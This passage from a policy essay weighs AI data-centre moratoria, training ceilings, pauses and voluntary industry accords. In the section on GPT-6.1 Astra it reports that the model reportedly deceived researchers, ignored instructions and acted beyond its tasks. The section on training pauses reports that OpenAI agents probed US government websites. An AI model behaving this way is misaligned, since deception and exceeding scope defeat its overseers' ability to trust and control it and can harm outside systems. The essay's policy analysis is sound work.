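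States have moved faster than Congress. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners, reports that New York's governor announced a one-year moratorium. UA.News reports that Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, intends to halt new projects until the state has new safeguards. Heffernan cites an estimate that Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

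This seems to be some evidence that unbuilt things are easy to restrict, since a planned data centre has no customers and few workers, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that local measures would mostly leave existing projects alone. But the campaign also has supporters who expect to lose something if the data centres are built, such as cheap electricity, clean water or a quiet street. Farmers who saved seed opposed sterile seeds for a similar reason. A training run inside an existing data centre does not affect any new neighbours, so a limit on computation might not get the same support.

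A construction ban would also affect existing users more than a training ceiling would. If demand for today's models grows and nobody can build more data centres, companies will have to raise prices or ration access. A training ceiling might free some chips for current users.

### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model did not meet safety standards.

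OpenAI did not reverse its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it reversed its first attempt to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, within days. The same company made both decisions, and nobody had confided in Astra for a year or built a business on it, so the comparison offers some support for the view that withholding a model is easier than withdrawing one.

There are other explanations, though. The tests had shown that the model was a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers could also still use GPT-6 Astra instead. In October OpenAI released another substitute, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says matches GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, or chunk of text (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets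 OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)).

OpenAI also didn't give up much. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks for a replacement, whereas Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds has lasted much longer.

The developer's wishes may explain these outcomes better than the number of users does. OpenAI wanted to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it also wanted GPT-4o gone when it permanently retired that model. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 and soon resumed sales. A fair test would be a government order to withhold a model that worked well and that its developer wanted to sell, but there was no such case in 2026.

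### Training pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its training, which is closer to what a ceiling would require. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) probed American government websites (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting the models' internet access.

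The pauses show that a leading company can stop training for weeks and stay in business. OpenAI lost time against its rivals, but existing customers lost little, which fits the case for restricting models before they are built. However, OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart. Under its own rules, it should halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, but only until it has specified suitable safeguards. Terra reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. The rules can therefore delay a model, but they do not permanently keep a dangerous capability off the market.

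### What the companies were willing to sign

Several heads of AI companies say they would accept a slowdown if everyone else did. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

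In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and for cooperation between governments. ANI, an Indian news agency, reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Admitting evaluators was the only step a company could take without its rivals, and the one that would slow it down least. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

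On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An earlier executive order set up another voluntary scheme, under which developers share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

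The companies accepted inspection but left themselves free to train successors to their current models. If a lack of users were the main thing that made restriction easy, they might instead have agreed to limits on future models and resisted interference with current ones. Their choice is what one would expect if they value their next models at least as much as their present ones. It is also close to Leicht's recommendation to begin with transparency, then build up independent auditing, and restrict only what the auditors find unsafe.

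### Borrowing from earlier restrictions

Europe's pause on engineered crops exempted the ones farmers already grew, and a ceiling on training could likewise exempt existing models. The exemption would also need to cover some updates. Aguirre would count all the computation that goes into a model, including what went into any earlier model it builds on, so that nobody could split one huge run into many small ones. By that count, GPT-4 is already over a ceiling of $10^{25}$ operations, so every later fix to it would be illegal without that exemption.

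A government could instead allow each existing model a little extra training every year. For example, one per cent of GPT-4's original computation would be $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and Scher and colleagues would permit a run of that size under supervision. Even a small amount of training can add a dangerous skill, so someone would have to test the model afterwards. The exemption should probably not cover new models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer could then build any model and call it a research tool.

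Good substitutes would help win over users but would do less to persuade developers. Aguirre suggests combining specialised systems with a general model of modest size, so that people can follow what each part does. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. A hospital that wants to read scans may need only a specialised system. But superintelligence has no close substitute for a company that has told investors it will build it, or for a government that wants it for military power. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's replacements for CFCs is cheaper and more efficient models. Terra suggests there is a market for them, but it also shows that a cheaper model can still be dangerous.

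A treaty on AI could offer a share of the permitted computing power to countries that might otherwise stay out and become havens, much as the ozone fund compensated countries to join. Compensating companies would be harder to justify and much more expensive. If a government promised to cover losses on all future data centres, investors would build more of them, so it would have to set a cut-off date and compensate only for data centres built by then. It could also pay only the difference between what a data centre would have earned and what it can still earn from permitted work.

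Fixed review dates would reassure people who fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. None of the four proposals in the table has one, since they all end when somebody meets a condition. Such conditions can end a pause too early or too late. The pause in the superintelligence bill would end once a new department was staffed and had issued its rules, so a president could shorten it by rushing the rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

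Setting an end date for a pause also has a drawback, because companies would spend the pause preparing to restart. If software kept improving threefold a year during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards would achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation before. Leicht counts the lack of such a backlog of unused improvements as one of the best features of AI today. AI Impacts expects software to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere, but companies that knew when the pause would end would have good reason to keep their researchers.

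A review also needs a rule for what happens if nobody can agree. Governments could review a ceiling on training every two years, but the ceiling would stay in force unless they voted to change it, like the moratorium on sterile seeds. Developers would then have to show that a larger model was safe, but they would know when they could next make their case.
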